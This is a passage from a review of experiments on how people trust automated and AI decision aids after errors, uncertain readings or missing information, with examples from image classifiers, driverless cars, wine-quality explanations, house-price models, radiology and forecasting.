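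The classifier mislabelled the first image, the last, one at a random position, or none. Every mistake was a false positive, in which the classifier flagged something harmless as dangerous. The researchers chose severe and minor mistakes using severity ratings from a separate group of 117 people. Two settings, two levels of severity and four timings made 16 groups of about 23 participants. Afterwards, the participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

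| Average trust | Error on first image | Error on last image | Error at random position | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-error groups | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor-error groups | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

A minor mistake made no difference to trust, whenever it occurred. A severe mistake lowered trust, most of all when it came on the last image. The two averages in the "no error" column differ by 0.14 even though neither group saw a mistake, which gives an idea of how much these numbers vary by chance. Average trust differed by 0.26 between people who saw a severe mistake at the start and those who saw one at the end, which is not much larger. When the researchers left out the no-error groups, severity and timing each remained just significant (p = 0.043 and 0.047), but the evidence that they interact weakened (p = 0.08).

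Every participant who saw a mistake saw exactly one in fourteen. Severe and minor mistakes were therefore equally strong evidence of how often the classifier errs. They differed in their stakes, the S in the formula for expected loss. Severity should therefore raise perceived risk, but it is less obvious why it should lower trust in the classifier's competence. One participant explained the reaction well: "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

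The questionnaire can't separate trust from perceived risk. Three of its twelve items concern negative consequences, the need for caution and whether using the device is risky, so a quarter of the "trust" score is close to a measure of perceived risk. Someone could think the classifier just as competent as before but score lower because they worry more about its rare mistakes. The wording of the feedback could also have influenced ratings as much as the image did, since a sample screen in the appendix describes the mistake as very minor.

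Freel and colleagues also report that severe late mistakes damaged trust in the military setting but not on social media, though their data don't establish this difference. A severe mistake on the last image lowered trust by 0.85 in the military groups and 0.55 in the social media groups, compared with no mistake. Only the military drop was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the drops differ. The direct test of whether the setting changed the combined effect of severity and timing was not significant (p = 0.58).

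### Losing trust and getting it back

Earlier findings on the timing of failures conflict. Freel and colleagues cite one robot study in which failures at the end of a task did the most damage, and another in which severe errors at the start did. Ebinger and colleagues found the same conflict in research on other kinds of automation and attributed it to differences in measurement. A questionnaire given after the session gives more weight to late failures because they are still fresh in memory. Summing ratings taken during the session makes early failures look worse, because the total includes the whole slow recovery from them but only part of the recovery from late ones.

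In a simulator study, researchers compared each driver's trust rating just before a failure with the rating just after it. The failures came in the third drive, which had none of the rain or payment threats of the high-risk drive. The car swerved into the next lane twice, for about twenty seconds each time, early in the drive for 20 people and late for the other 20. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one. This difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.63), but with groups this small, the study could have missed a true difference of ten percentage points.

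Drivers who experienced early failures already reported higher trust ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and their ratings kept rising over the next few measurements until they had fully recovered. They watched the road more during the failures but soon went back to the videos they were allowed to watch.

This may explain the result with the fourteen images. People who saw a severe mistake on the first image then saw thirteen correct labels before rating the classifier, while those who saw it on the last image rated the classifier near the bottom of the dip. A late error may do no more damage than an early one, but leave less time to recover before the questionnaire. The distinction matters to designers mainly when people have to keep using a system after its mistake.

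General danger seems to have a more lasting effect. Trust averaged 3.77 out of 7 over the whole high-risk drive, compared with 5.72 on the low-risk drive. Drivers took control an average of 3.3 times instead of 1.3, and spent 27% of the time looking at their videos instead of 42%. The high-risk drive had slight swerves at intervals and constant rain, so drivers had less reason to regain trust. Everyone did the low-risk drive first, but Ebinger and colleagues point out that trust usually grows with use, so this order would have reduced the difference they found.

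When the car swerved, drivers could see the lane markings but not the car's sensor data. They could therefore tell that the car was in the wrong place, but not whether it had detected the lane incorrectly or steered badly.

### Algorithm aversion

Quick recovery is hard to reconcile with Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people are reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it err and called this "algorithm aversion". Their participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, sometimes their own. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when it had done better than the human.

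The algorithm forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, which nobody can predict exactly from an application file. Many of its misses therefore came from bad luck or missing information and were not decision errors in the sense used here. Participants also made only one choice after watching the algorithm, and they could choose a human forecast instead. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study, by contrast, stayed in the car and saw it drive properly again. Aversion is probably strongest when people can stop using the system immediately.

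In later work (2018), the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The minor mistakes in Freel and colleagues' study caused no aversion, while the participants who sorted tissue pictures followed the AI despite noticing its errors.

That last result has a limitation, because Vicente and Matute deliberately kept the AI's mistakes out of the first ten pictures to prevent a bad first impression. They cite Vered and colleagues (2023), whose participants were more reluctant to accept an AI's advice after a bad first impression. After seeing an error, people can rely on a system too little, too much, or less for a short time. Their response seems to depend on the order of events, the alternatives and the seriousness of the mistake, so people do not always abandon algorithms that err.

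### A ride with errors and a ride without

*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate result for perceived risk, unlike the experiments described so far in this section. Its 70 participants watched two recorded rides in real driverless cars. One ride went smoothly. In the other, the car could not get through a construction zone, a remote support team gave it wrong guidance, and the car did not clearly explain why it needed help.

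Before the rides, one group heard that driverless cars crash more often than human drivers, 9.1 times per million miles compared with 4.1. Another heard that human error causes 94% of serious crashes and that automation could prevent many of them. A third group received no information. The researchers measured trust right after this step, and both trust and perceived risk after each ride. The averages below are on seven-point scales.

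| Prior information | Perceived risk, smooth ride | Perceived risk, ride with errors | Trust, smooth ride | Trust, ride with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rates | 3.94 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 3.22 |
| Safety benefits | 3.66 | 4.99 | 5.35 | 3.49 |
| None | 3.86 | 5.40 | 5.18 | 3.39 |

The errors raised perceived risk by 1.3 to 1.5 points in every group, a very strong effect (F(1,67) = 81.28, p < 0.001). The prior information had no reliable effect on perceived risk (F(2,67) = 0.59, p = 0.56), but it had clearly changed trust before the rides, accounting for about 43% of the variation in trust between people.

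What people had heard mattered until they saw a car drive, and after that their judgments depended on what they saw. Trust scores after the rides, like perceived risk, did not depend reliably on the information, so the results do not fit a division in which information shapes trust and errors shape perceived risk. The change over time is plausible because several minutes of watching a particular car is better evidence about that car than a crash rate for driverless cars in general.

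There are two reasons for caution about the missing effect of information. First, the researchers did not measure perceived risk before the rides, so the information may have changed it temporarily or not at all. Second, the test for an effect of information was less sensitive than the test for an effect of errors. Everyone saw both rides, so the effect of errors could be measured within each person, while the effect of information had to be measured between three groups of about 23 people. A modest effect of information could have gone undetected.

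The strong effect of errors is partly built into the measure, which covers reliability and uncertainty about performance as well as accidents and safety. The participants were sitting at a desk, and people who have just watched a car get stuck will rate it as less reliable whether or not they feel in danger. The measures of emotion and trust that Avetisyan and colleagues used overlap in a similar way. Feelings of confidence statistically accounted for 47% of the effect of errors on trust, compared with 18% for anxiety and 11% for hostility. But "confident" and "secure" are near-synonyms for trust, and participants rated their feelings and their trust at the same time.

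The main difficulty in separating the two sources of risk is that the cause of the bad ride is unclear. The researchers attribute the trouble in the construction zone to limitations in either the software or the mapping data. If the map was out of date, the car had bad input. The remote team's wrong guidance was certainly bad input to the car, although a passenger might count the team as part of the system. Viewers could see the construction zone but not the map, so they couldn't tell a poor decision from a reasonable one based on false information. The evidence that the bad ride increased perceived risk is convincing, but the increase can't be attributed to decision errors. To separate the causes, the researchers would need to show two bad rides that look the same on screen and tell viewers that the map was wrong in one and correct in the other.

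## Experiments with uncertain measurements

Vicente and Matute gave their simulated AI perfect pictures and made it mislabel some of them. An experiment on input uncertainty needs to do the reverse, pairing readings that people have reason to doubt with correct outputs. Doubtful readings often lead to wrong outputs, but the experimenter knows the right answers and can choose cases where they don't. For example, she can show "18 kg ± 2" on the dose calculator's screen and use only children for whom the dose is right. Participants then see a doubtful weight, and a decision error can't explain their reactions.

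An experimenter can also add random noise of a known size to real measurements, or state the chance that a reading is wrong, such as one in five. An error range is more useful than a chance of error because people can work out whether the uncertainty could change their decision. Suppose a child needs 10 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and the drug comes in 100-milligram tablets. A child of 18 ± 2 kilograms needs between 160 and 200 milligrams, which rounds to two tablets either way. A child of 15 ± 2 kilograms needs between 130 and 170 milligrams, which could round to one tablet or two, so someone should weigh the child again.

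Many people find ranges hard to read, though. *Where Are You?*, a study of location judgments on GPS-like maps, cites research showing that people do not understand confidence intervals well. The blue circle around a phone's position is one such interval. Earlier work on map symbols found that fuzziness and graded point size were the most intuitive signs of uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they piloted violin plots, which are widest where a value is most likely. Many online participants could not learn to read them well enough to pass a comprehension test, so the main experiment used plus-or-minus numbers. In other pilots, people who had passed a graph-literacy test trusted the system more with violin plots than with plain bars. The format of a display can therefore change trust even when the uncertainty is the same.

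### Doubt about a reading and doubt about an answer

Many systems instead display confidence in their output. A nurse who sees "70% confident" beside a dose does not know what to check, just as with a general warning. If she sees an error range beside the patient's weight, she knows to check the scale.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compares two ways of showing an AI's confidence in its output. The 104 participants played customer-service staff and matched emails to prepared replies. The AI ranked eight replies by how likely each was to fit, and displayed this likelihood as a decimal to one group and as a traffic light to the other. For two of the ten emails, it ranked the correct reply second. Participants could read the emails, so these were decision errors on input they could see.

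On one of these two emails, the AI gave the wrong reply a score of 0.50 and the correct one 0.24, shown as a yellow light and a red light respectively. Of the participants who saw decimals, 51 of 53 still chose correctly, compared with 43 of 51 who saw lights. On the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. Participants who saw lights did better on this email, with 45 of 51 choosing correctly, compared with 35 of 53 who saw decimals. Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light steered people away from the correct reply, while people decided for themselves when both lights were yellow.

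That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one email for each pattern. The groups also differed on an email that the AI had ranked correctly, and the researchers could not explain why. They did not measure trust. Every participant saw some form of confidence display, so the experiment compares formats but does not test whether displaying confidence helps.

Lim and Dey (2011) measured people's impressions of two applications, one that responded to a person's location and one that responded to sound. Explanations of how the applications worked improved those impressions when certainty was high, but harmed them when an application behaved appropriately and displayed low certainty. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as showing that displaying high uncertainty lowers trust even if the model behaves correctly.

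Later researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty this was. Markus and colleagues describe it as uncertainty in the model's input features, and Wang and colleagues as uncertainty in the model. The two are easy to confuse because an application of this kind first infers where someone is and then acts on that location, so the location is both the output of the sensing step and the input to the next. Wang and colleagues' description seems closer, since the displayed certainty concerned the application's conclusion and not any single reading.

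Users could reasonably lose trust in the application even though it was behaving correctly, because they could not know that in advance. If an application displays 60% certainty and the figure is accurate, it will be wrong in four out of ten such cases, so a user who trusts it less is well calibrated even when it turns out to be right. The loss of trust would be a mistake only if the displayed certainty were too low.

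In *Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence*, Antifakos, Kern and colleagues assume that systems with uncertain or incomplete sensor input are unlikely ever to be perfectly reliable. According to Wang and colleagues, that study found that displaying uncertainty can shorten a task when the uncertainty is low, whereas Rukzio and colleagues (2006) found that doing so can slow people down.

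A newer experiment varied the uncertainty in data but involved no automated decision. Arizona State University's *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026) describes U.S. maps on which blue circles marked data points. The circles were crisp on the standard maps and increasingly blurred on maps with low, moderate and high uncertainty. Participants rated how accurate and trustworthy each map felt, as the university's *The map that finds the truth and loses you* explains. They consistently rated the uncertain maps as less trustworthy.

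The researchers distinguish cognitive trust, a belief that the data are accurate, from affective trust, a belief in the integrity of whoever presents them. A single trust rating combines the two. Lower cognitive trust in a blurred map is reasonable because its data are less certain, but lower affective trust would penalise the mapmaker for being honest about that uncertainty.

### Tracing an error range through a model

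If displaying uncertainty reduces trust, a designer might want to give the uncertain reading less influence on the system's output. Wang and colleagues compared these two approaches using software that predicts the quality of red wine from five chemical properties. The model was a small neural network trained on real wines that experts had scored. Its predicted scores ranged from 0 to 100, with an average of 50.

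A neural network does not show how much each property contributed to a score, so the researchers used LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME approximates the network with a simple weighted sum that holds only near the wine in question. It generates many slightly different wines, runs each through the network, and looks for the weights that best reproduce the network's scores. Wines most like the original count most. In symbols, LIME chooses the weights w to minimise

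Σ c(x) · [f(x) − g(x)]² + λ Σ w_d², where g(x) = Σ w_d x_d

Here f(x) is the network's score for a sampled wine, g(x) is the weighted sum's score, and c(x) is larger for wines closer to the original. The second term keeps the weights small, and λ sets how strongly. The contribution of property d, called its attribution, is its weight times its value. Participants saw the attributions as points above or below the average score.

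Wang and colleagues then used Monte Carlo sampling to calculate how uncertainty in a reading affects its attribution. They drew many possible values from the reading's error distribution and calculated the attribution for each. The spread of the results is the uncertainty in the attribution. For a weighted sum, this uncertainty equals the weight times the error in the reading. For example, if each extra percentage point of alcohol adds two points to the score, a reading uncertain by one percentage point makes the attribution uncertain by two points.

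Independent errors partly cancel, so the uncertainty in the total is smaller than the sum of the individual uncertainties. In an example from the study's tutorial, two attributions are uncertain by 1.5 and 0.4 points, and their total is uncertain by √(1.5² + 0.4²), or about 1.6 points, instead of 1.9. One person in the pilot interviews asked why the numbers did not add up.

To play down uncertain readings, Wang and colleagues changed the second term of the formula to

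λ Σ σ_d² w_d²

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the error in property d. A property with no measurement error now carries no penalty, and doubling the error quadruples the penalty. The fit therefore gives less weight to uncertain properties and adjusts the other weights to stay close to the network's scores. In one wine, the alcohol reading was uncertain by 1.0 percentage point and the reading for vinegar taint by 0.2 grams per litre:

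| Property | Uncertainty in the reading | Attribution before | Attribution after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | ±1.0 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Vinegar taint | ±0.2 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| pH | none | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sulphates | none | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Sulphites | none | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Total | | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Alcohol had by far the largest attribution before the change, but afterwards its attribution was slightly smaller than that of sulphites. The total changed by only 0.3 points. Nobody measured the alcohol again, and the network stayed the same.

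### Inspecting wine with doubtful readings

In the main experiment, participants played quality inspectors who had to accept wines that scored above 50 and reject the rest. Wang and colleagues analysed data from 131 online workers. Each worker used two of five versions of the system, judging 15 wines with each. One version gave no explanation, and "Baseline" gave ordinary attributions. "Show" added the uncertainty of each attribution, "Suppress" gave the played-down attributions, and "ShowSuppress" gave these with their remaining uncertainty.

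All the wines were borderline, with predicted scores between 40 and 60, and half deserved rejection. The system's score always fell on the correct side of 50, but participants did not know this, and a note on each page warned that the system might be wrong.

After each set of wines, participants rated their trust in the system's estimates, their confidence in their own decisions and the system's helpfulness. For each wine, they also gave their own score with an error range. The table shows the main results. "Similar" means no reliable difference from Baseline, and the rating scales run from −3 to 3.

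| Measure | Baseline | Show | Suppress | ShowSuppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per wine | 15.3 | 18.3 | similar | similar |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 (similar) | 13.9 | 13.6 (similar) |
| Trust | 1.35 | similar | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Confidence | 1.22 | similar | 1.74 | similar |
| Participant's error range ÷ system's original range | 1.21 | similar | 0.97 | 1.06 |

Adding uncertainty to the explanation made participants three seconds slower per wine and had little other effect. Playing down the uncertain readings raised trust by more than half a point, and participants found both versions that did this more helpful than Baseline.

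The paper's conclusion lists better decision quality among the benefits of suppression, but the results only partly support this. Decision quality meant how close a participant's score came to the wine's true score. Scores were closer with Suppress than with Show, but not reliably closer than with Baseline. Participants did make reliably more correct decisions to accept or reject with Suppress, by 1.3 out of 15.

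Show did not change average trust, but individual reactions differed. In interviews with 12 people, one said that seeing the uncertainty in each attribution made her trust the system more, because she could see where the overall range came from. She also used it to support her existing belief that low vinegar taint should improve a wine's score. When she saw an attribution of −0.1 ± 1.0, she added a point. Another participant widened his own range after seeing the extra numbers, although they only broke down an uncertainty that was already on the screen.

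People who dislike uncertainty reacted differently from those who tolerate it. With Show, less tolerant participants' scores differed from the system's by an average of 3.58 points, compared with 2.11 for more tolerant participants. Less tolerant participants were also much more confident with Suppress than with Baseline (1.86 versus 0.64). This analysis was exploratory and split participants at the median score on a short questionnaire, so it supports running another experiment more than it supports any design choice.

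The gain in trust is hard to interpret, partly because every version displayed the uncertainty of the readings, including the version with no explanation. Two properties were always uncertain, by the same relative amount. The experiment varied only the explanation and held the input uncertainty and the system's correctness fixed. Nobody worked with readings without uncertainty, so the experiment did not measure how much trust people lose when they learn that a reading is uncertain.

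Second, just before participants rated their trust, they saw how many wines they had judged correctly. People who used Suppress usually saw a better result. Some of their extra trust may have come from learning that they had done well rather than from the explanation.

Third, on the page for the played-down versions, participants were asked to use those attributions for their decisions. They could see the originals by moving the mouse over the picture, but the instruction gave them a reason to stay close to the new score even if they found it unconvincing.

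### Less risk or less perceived risk

Changing the explanation does not change the network. In the formula from the dose calculators, P(wrong) = (1 − q)e + qr, the rate of bad readings (q) and the network's error rates on good readings (e) and bad readings (r) all stay the same. Only people's estimates of these rates can change.

Participants' error ranges suggest that their estimates did change. People gave ranges about 21% wider than the system's with Baseline, but slightly narrower than the system's original range with Suppress, even though the alcohol reading was just as uncertain. Wang and colleagues did not ask about perceived risk, and misjudging a wine does little harm, but these ranges are close to the probability component of perceived risk.

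Some participants seem to have misunderstood the system. One trusted it more because she thought suppression would "eliminate the uncertainty in Alcohol and Vinegar Taint measurement". Another preferred it because she no longer had to consider the uncertainty of the readings: "I just assume the system already accounts for it". A nurse who made the same assumption on a ward would stop reweighing children.

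A better argument for suppression is that the suppressed attributions add up to a different score, 52.6 instead of 52.3 in the example, which depends less on the doubtful reading. Inspectors who adopt this score are in effect using a second predictor. If it were more accurate when readings were bad, their real risk would fall even though the network had not changed.

Wang and colleagues tested something close to this in simulations by adding noise to the readings and measuring how far the explanation's score moved from the network's score for the original reading. Suppression was most likely to help where the ordinary explanation already matched the network poorly. However, they compared the explanation with the network's output, not with the wine's true quality, so an explanation could match the network closely even when the network was wrong.

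The experiment with inspectors could not settle the question either, because the system was right about every wine. Anything that made people agree with the system more often therefore also made them more accurate. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the system correct, partly because users need feedback and many trials to learn when a system fails. They expect that suppression would also lead to inappropriate trust in wrong predictions, but leave testing this to later work.

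Suppose the system were right about 80 wines in 100, and Suppress improved decisions on those wines as much as it did in the experiment. Inspectors would then make about seven more correct decisions. The gain would disappear if suppression also made them accept seven wrong verdicts, out of the remaining 20, that they would otherwise have caught. This could easily happen if they had been checking those verdicts because they doubted the alcohol reading.

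Wang and colleagues retrained the predictor with a similar penalty, so that the network itself learned to depend less on uncertain readings. They calculated attributions with integrated gradients, a method based on how the network's output changes as each input changes. They could not use LIME, because its weights are not a direct function of the network's internal settings.

In the simulations, the retrained network's scores changed less when the readings were noisy, and with a moderate penalty they were also closer to the wines' true quality. This lowers r, so the reduction in risk is real. Too strong a penalty made the scores worse, presumably because a network that ignores a noisy reading also loses any information the reading contained. The method is unsuitable for some systems. A dose calculator that depended less on weight would calculate the wrong dose, so it needs a more accurate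 scale instead.

Wang and colleagues left the retrained network out of the experiment with inspectors because it would have given different predictions for the same wines, and those differences could have caused any change in trust. In the simulations, however, the two methods produced attributions that were more than five times closer to each other than to the ordinary ones. An inspector who sees a short bar for alcohol therefore cannot tell whether the prediction depends less on alcohol or only the explanation has changed. Wang and colleagues recommend that designers who change only the explanation show both versions together, with the ordinary one as the main explanation, and remind users of the difference.

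## Experiments in which the system lacks relevant information

The wine inspectors knew that the alcohol reading was doubtful because the screen showed its error range. Users usually get no such warning when a system lacks a relevant fact. For example, a dose calculator with no field for earlier doses shows the same number for a child who has had no medicine and a child who received a full dose in the ambulance. The calculator does the arithmetic correctly but with incomplete input, as did the insulin apps that left out earlier injections.

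The nurse's best response depends on whether the missing fact is known or can be found out. If the ambulance crew told her about the dose, she has to correct the calculator's answer herself. If nobody at the bedside knows the fact but a blood test could reveal it, she can order the test. Checking cannot reveal other facts, such as how many patients will arrive tomorrow.

Most of the relevant experiments involve either private information, which the user has and the system lacks, or outcomes that nobody can predict. Users with private information need to depart from the system's output in the right cases. When nobody can predict the outcome, users often do best to accept the system's output even though it will frequently be wrong.

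### Correcting for a fact the system lacks

The right correction is often smaller than it seems, because a missing fact tends to go along with facts that the system has. Suppose a program estimates house prices from the year of construction, and an extra bathroom adds $20,000 to an otherwise identical house. Newer houses usually have more bathrooms, so the program's estimate for a new house already includes some of their value. In a simple additive model, the correction is

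correction = c × (z − ẑ)

where z is the true value of the missing fact, ẑ is the value to expect given the system's own inputs, and c is the amount that each unit adds. If houses built in 2004 have two bathrooms on average, a 2004 house with two needs no correction. If houses built in 1920 average 1.2, a 1920 house with two needs an extra $16,000.

The same reasoning applies to the value of the system's advice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect of AI assistance to two main factors, one of which is how much the AI's information adds to what the person already knows.

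To correct for facts the system lacks, people have to know which ones are missing, and often they don't. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes staff at a child-abuse hotline who heard each caller's account while using a risk model built on administrative records. In interviews, the staff said they were unsure which information the model had.

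Holstein and colleagues tested whether reminders would help. Their 664 participants predicted the sale prices of 24 houses from eight features and a model's estimate. The model used only five of the features because the researchers had removed the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of material and finish, which cut its accuracy from about 81% to 70%. The missing features would have raised the model's estimate for half of the houses and lowered it for the other half, so participants could not succeed by always adding a little to the estimate.

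One group received no prompt. Another learned at the start which three features the model lacked. A third group got the same message and also saw those features highlighted for every house. All participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses but not after the last 12. The main results come from the last 12.

The repeated reminders changed how participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale made their predictions. Without the reminders, many of these experienced participants seem to have relied on their own judgment and given the model little weight. One participant who had seen only the initial prompt wrote that the model's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all", partly because they were missing information. This is an overstatement, since a model that doesn't account for bathrooms can still be informative about age and condition. With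 reminders, experienced participants' predictions followed a combination of the model's estimate and the missing features much more closely.

One participant who saw the reminders worked out nearly the right method, which was to assume that the model was "taking an average stance" on the unknown features and then move the price up or down. The formula differs only in that it uses the average for similar houses.

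But the reminders did not reliably improve accuracy. Participants' predictions were closer to the true price than the model's by about $17,500 with no prompt, $15,600 with the initial prompt and $20,200 with repeated reminders. The initial prompt alone increased the error among less experienced participants. Holstein and colleagues suggest that knowing the model lacked information led these participants to adjust their predictions unhelpfully, and that repeated reminders of the specific features prevented this.

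The reminders helped so little partly because people managed without them. Participants in all groups learned to use the bathrooms and the material rating, probably because they saw only eight features and got feedback on 12 houses. A nurse looking through a long patient record, who seldom learns whether a dose was ideal, would find this much harder.

Only 4% of participants mentioned taking the heating into account, but ignoring it did little harm. Heating predicts prices well on its own, but the model's other features already contained most of the same information. Adding heating therefore raised accuracy by only 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for the material rating. The experiment used the same model throughout and varied what participants were told about its missing inputs, but it did not measure trust or perceived risk.

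### Giving every recommendation the same weight

One participant in the house-price experiment noticed, without prompting, that the model was sometimes very accurate and sometimes far off, and so "used it as sort of a middle ground". In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) call a similar habit naïve advice weighting. They hypothesise that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, always giving the algorithm the same weight, whether or not they have valuable private information.

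Suppose a nurse always averages her own dose estimate with a calculator's. The calculator recommends 100 milligrams for a child who has just had a full dose, which only the nurse knows. She correctly estimates zero, but averaging gives 50. For the next child, she has no extra information. The calculator correctly recommends 100 milligrams and she guesses 140, so the average is 120. She relied on the calculator too much for the first child and too little for the second.

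Her average reliance might look sensible in a study that recorded only how far people moved towards the advice. To detect the mistake, researchers need to know when the person had relevant information that the system lacked.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that organisations ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have, rather than asking them for a complete forecast. The paper proves that, in simplified models, this gives more accurate results when human judgments contain random error. The intuition is that someone who makes a whole forecast adds error to every part of it, including the parts that the algorithm already handles well. With this method, the nurse would answer "minus 100" for the first child and "no change" for the second.

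### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is a more likely explanation if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if the patient has no cough, but a program that uses only the image lacks this information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients.

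The radiologists always had the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also had the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, both or neither. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray. For each disease, they gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers treated the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, because many of these diseases have no definitive test.

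The clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4.0% closer to the experts' judgment. This gain is small, roughly 0.01 compared with an average deviation of 0.22. It may also be somewhat inflated, because the five experts had read the same history, which makes agreement more likely. However, the findings held when the researchers defined the correct answer in several other ways.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions did influence them, moving their answers 18% closer to the AI's. They made the radiologists more accurate when the AI predicted with confidence that a disease was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. They also made the radiologists less accurate in cases where they would have confidently ruled out a disease without the AI.

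Extra information should not make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with such a reasoner using the formula

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the patient has the disease than when the patient does not. An ideal reasoner sets b and d to 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what she has already seen.

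The radiologists departed from this ideal by giving the AI's evidence less weight than their own (b was smaller than d) and by treating the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

These mistakes have opposite effects, but they don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 0.25. On its own, the AI's prediction would be nine times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. But she has already noticed most of what the AI picked up, so for her the factor should be only 1.5. The correct odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of 27%. If she treats the prediction as fully independent evidence, she gets odds of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, or 69%. If she also gives it half the proper weight (b = 0.5), the factor falls to the square root of 9, which is 3, and her estimate is 43%, still much higher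 than the correct 27%.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the AI's prediction would do no harm by itself. A person who makes only this error adjusts her judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision she changes is one that an ideal reasoner would change too. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice, so they conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

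In a survey at the end, only 16% of these radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, so low trust does not seem to explain most of the underweighting. In later work on collaboration between people and AI, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) attribute underuse of AI predictions more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to too little confidence in the AI. If that holds for nurses, a nurse who overrides the calculator too often might still give it a good trust score.

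The radiology experiment shows how useful the clinical history was to the radiologists. The AI never had that history, so the experiment does not show whether people respond differently to a system when its input is incomplete. The radiologists also reported how likely a disease was, not how risky they thought it would be to rely on the AI.

### Outcomes nobody can predict

When the missing fact is unknowable, even the best possible system will often be wrong, and nobody can correct its errors in advance. A sensible person would still use the system whenever its average error is smaller than that of any alternative. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, in which people were less likely to use the best possible algorithm when outcomes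 were less predictable.

In some of these studies, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best available strategy. The algorithm made no decision errors in the strict sense, so any miss came from chance. The researchers varied how unpredictable the outcomes were. According to an account by Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, people increasingly chose their own forecasts as outcomes became less predictable, even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average.

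Dietvorst and Bharti explain this by diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between misses of 10 and 12. For example, if felt error is the square root of actual error, going from 0 to 2 adds 1.41 to the felt error, while going from 10 to 12 adds only 0.30.

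The square root is only an illustration, but it can produce the choice that Dietvorst and Bharti observed. Suppose a shopkeeper needs to forecast bread sales. On a predictable street, the shop sells either 98 or 102 loaves with equal chance. On an unpredictable street, it sells either 80 or 120. An algorithm that always forecasts 100 misses by 2 on the predictable street and by 20 on the unpredictable one. The shopkeeper's hunches are exactly right half the time and otherwise miss by 14 on the predictable street and by 50 on the unpredictable one.

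| Street | Forecaster | Misses by | Average error | Average felt error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Algorithm | 2 every time | 2 | 1.41 |
| Predictable | Shopkeeper | 0 or 14 | 7 | 1.87 |
| Unpredictable | Algorithm | 20 every time | 20 | 4.47 |
| Unpredictable | Shopkeeper | 0 or 50 | 25 | 3.54 |

The shopkeeper's average error is five loaves larger than the algorithm's on both streets. But when she judges by how bad the errors feel, she prefers the algorithm on the predictable street and her own judgment on the unpredictable one. On the unpredictable street, she is exactly right half the time, while the algorithm never can be. Her misses of 50 loaves also feel less than two and a half times as bad as misses of 20.

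Other experiments fit this explanation. When two forecasting models had the same average performance, participants preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to miss badly. In one experiment they were willing to pay more for such a model, although it offered the same expected earnings.

This differs from the algorithm aversion that follows a visible mistake, because people can prefer their own forecasts without having lost confidence in the algorithm's average accuracy. Whether the preference is unreasonable depends on the consequences of error. If only an exact answer is useful, as in guessing a lock combination, it makes sense to pick the forecaster most likely to be exactly right. With drug doses, avoiding large errors is usually more important. A dose 2 milligrams too high may do nothing, while one 50 milligrams too high could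 be fatal, so a nurse should give large errors more weight than their size alone would suggest.

### More use and less trust

A later experiment found the opposite effect on use. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had 609 people run an imaginary bread shop. Daily demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for others. In 30 of the rounds, most participants first chose how many loaves to order, then saw an AI's recommendation and could adopt it. A control group worked without the AI.

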